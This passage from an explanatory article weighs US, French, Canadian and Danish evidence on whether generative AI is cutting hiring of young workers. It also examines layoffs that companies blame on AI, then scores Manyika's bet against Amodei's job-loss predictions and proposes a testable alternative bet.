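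The figure may also be too high for the country as a whole. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the two results are close, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

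Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), found that fewer job openings overall explained the largest share of young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025. Demand for AI-related jobs explained a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new graduates. That measure captures employers looking for AI skills, so it may miss companies that gave beginners' work to a chatbot.

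AI probably explains more than a very small part of the gap in professional and technical work, but well under the full 19 per cent across the economy. The pattern of use, the gap's continuing growth and the drop in hiring are all consistent with an effect of AI. The education result and the national survey are good reasons not to attribute the whole gap to it.

### France, Canada and Denmark

Studies from other countries help because interest rates, employment laws and school closures differed there. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

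The French results resemble the American ones. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, found that since late 2022 companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and the rest. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

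French newspapers led with larger numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. These figures measure hiring rather than total employment, and Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending, too. If 75,000 fewer young people started permanent jobs in a year and a hypothetical 50,000 fewer left them, employment would fall by only 25,000. Young people who cannot get hired are still worse off, but those who already have jobs are more likely to keep them.

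The second Journal du Net article also reported that jobs that are easier to do from home are easier to automate. That makes it difficult to separate the effects of AI and remote work on employment in France, as in the United States.

Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion, that AI was not necessarily the reason young Canadians were having a harder time finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (3 November 2026). *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would reduce hiring in both kinds of job, whereas AI should mainly affect the jobs it can do. In the United States, hiring also slowed in both kinds of job, but it slowed more for young people in exposed ones.

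The best-known study to find no effect, by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, used detailed records of individual Danish workers and their workplaces. As Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise the results, AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours worked, and workplaces that adopted it neither created nor cut more jobs than others. Employment of young Danes had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but the comparison between workplaces suggested that AI was not responsible.

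This method has an advantage over the Stanford one because it measures who actually uses AI instead of which occupations could. But as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, companies choose whether to adopt AI. If growing companies adopt it sooner, their growth could conceal jobs that AI replaced. The Danish study dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover the following year, when the American gap continued to widen.

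In another 2025 study, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market and found no break in employment trends since ChatGPT's release. That does not conflict with the Stanford results, since a group that makes up less than a tenth of the workforce can do badly without changing the total much.

Economists at the French finance ministry's DG Trésor say that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few companies have adopted AI extensively. Findings across countries broadly show that total employment has held up. They differ on whether AI is holding back young people, and the evidence that it is doing so is strongest in the United States and France.

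### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoffs attributed to AI account for few jobs, though layoff announcements attract more attention than slow hiring. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 0.13 per cent of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. Employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people every month, so the layoffs that companies attributed to AI make up about 0.3 per cent of the total over the period.

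Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 can present layoffs as preparation for the future, and investors may reward it. Newton told Manyika that some chief executives were announcing cuts of 5 per cent "to prepare for the AI future". A company preparing for AI may not yet have a system that can do the work. It may also be cutting jobs to pay for computing power, in which case AI caused the layoffs without replacing anyone.

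The count also misses a great deal. A company that expects bad publicity can call the same layoff a restructuring. If it stops using freelancers or ends a contract with an outside call centre, its staff numbers do not change. Most importantly, the count cannot include vacancies that companies never advertised, and the Stanford and French studies both suggest that most of the adjustment has come through reduced hiring. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only 1.3 per cent of jobs, but the people affected would mostly be young.

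Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its previous trend, which is more than the number of layoffs companies have attributed to AI. AI may therefore have added more jobs nationally so far than those layoffs removed. But the new jobs do little for workers such as graphic designers, who cannot easily become electricians, and much of the construction work will end when the data centres are finished.

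The latest national figures are weak but far from catastrophic. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, with hiring stalled. A loss of 6,000 jobs out of 160 million is too small to distinguish from no change. The unemployment rate also makes conditions for new graduates look better than they are, because it leaves out anyone who has given up looking. St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that the share of new graduates with a job has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, and that slightly fewer of them are working or looking for work.

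### Scoring Manyika's bet

Manyika has won the part of his bet that looks back, since nowhere near half of all jobs have disappeared since 2024. His offer to bet on the next two years falls due in May 2028, and he is almost certain to win that too. For him to lose, about 80 million American jobs would have to disappear, an average of 4.4 million a month over the 18 months after November 2026. In April 2020, the worst month on record, employers cut about 20 million jobs as the pandemic closed much of the economy, and many of those workers were soon back at work. Manyika would lose only after the equivalent of four such months with no recovery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics should publish the result in early June 2028, and no later revision could plausibly change the winner.

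A bet made in May 2026 that AI would automate 10 per cent of jobs by May 2027 would be a closer contest, but the two sides would first have to agree on what "automate" means. If it means that the jobs disappear, the effect would be obvious, because payrolls would fall by about 16 million and unemployment would rise to around 13 per cent, assuming that everyone affected kept looking for work.

If the bet is about whether AI becomes able to do nearly all the work in 10 per cent of occupations, official statistics might not show the change. The Bureau counts how many people work in each occupation, but not how much of their work a machine could do. Its detailed survey of occupations also pools three years of responses and comes out about a year late, so even a sudden collapse in one occupation would look gradual. Manyika accepts that AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks in fewer than 10 per cent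 of occupations. If the true figure is 9 per cent, a small improvement in AI could win the bet for his opponent before anyone lost a job.

| Claim | Falls due | What US figures would have to show | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all jobs disappear in two years | May 2028 | About 80 million people on payrolls | About 160 million |
| A tenth of all jobs disappear in one year | May 2027 | About 144 million people on payrolls | About 160 million |
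| Amodei's range for unemployment | May 2030 at the latest | 10 to 20 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Amodei's loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 at the latest | No official series; the Stanford gap is a rough guide | 19 per cent shortfall |

Several outcomes would let both men say they had been right. If companies eliminated half of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 2030, the loss would be less than 3 per cent of all employment in the Stanford sample, and growth elsewhere could easily offset it. Amodei could then say that his warning about entry-level work had come true, while Manyika could say that total employment had held up and jobs had mostly changed.

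A recession would also make these predictions harder to judge. If unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2028 after a financial crisis, Amodei's number would be correct, though perhaps for the wrong reason, and Manyika would still win his bet by a wide margin. Suleyman and Manyika could also both claim to be right if AI took over most of an accountant's tasks while accounting firms kept their staff.

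A better bet would be one that either side could plausibly win, such as the size of the shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs. Stanford now updates its main results every month, and the shortfall grew by about 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 27 per cent in May 2028 and 36 per cent in May 2030, which is serious but short of half. Amodei would presumably expect it to grow faster as AI improves, and Manyika should expect it to level off or shrink if interest rates and the pandemic were the main causes. Amodei could bet that it will be above 27 per cent in May 2028, and Manyika that it won't.
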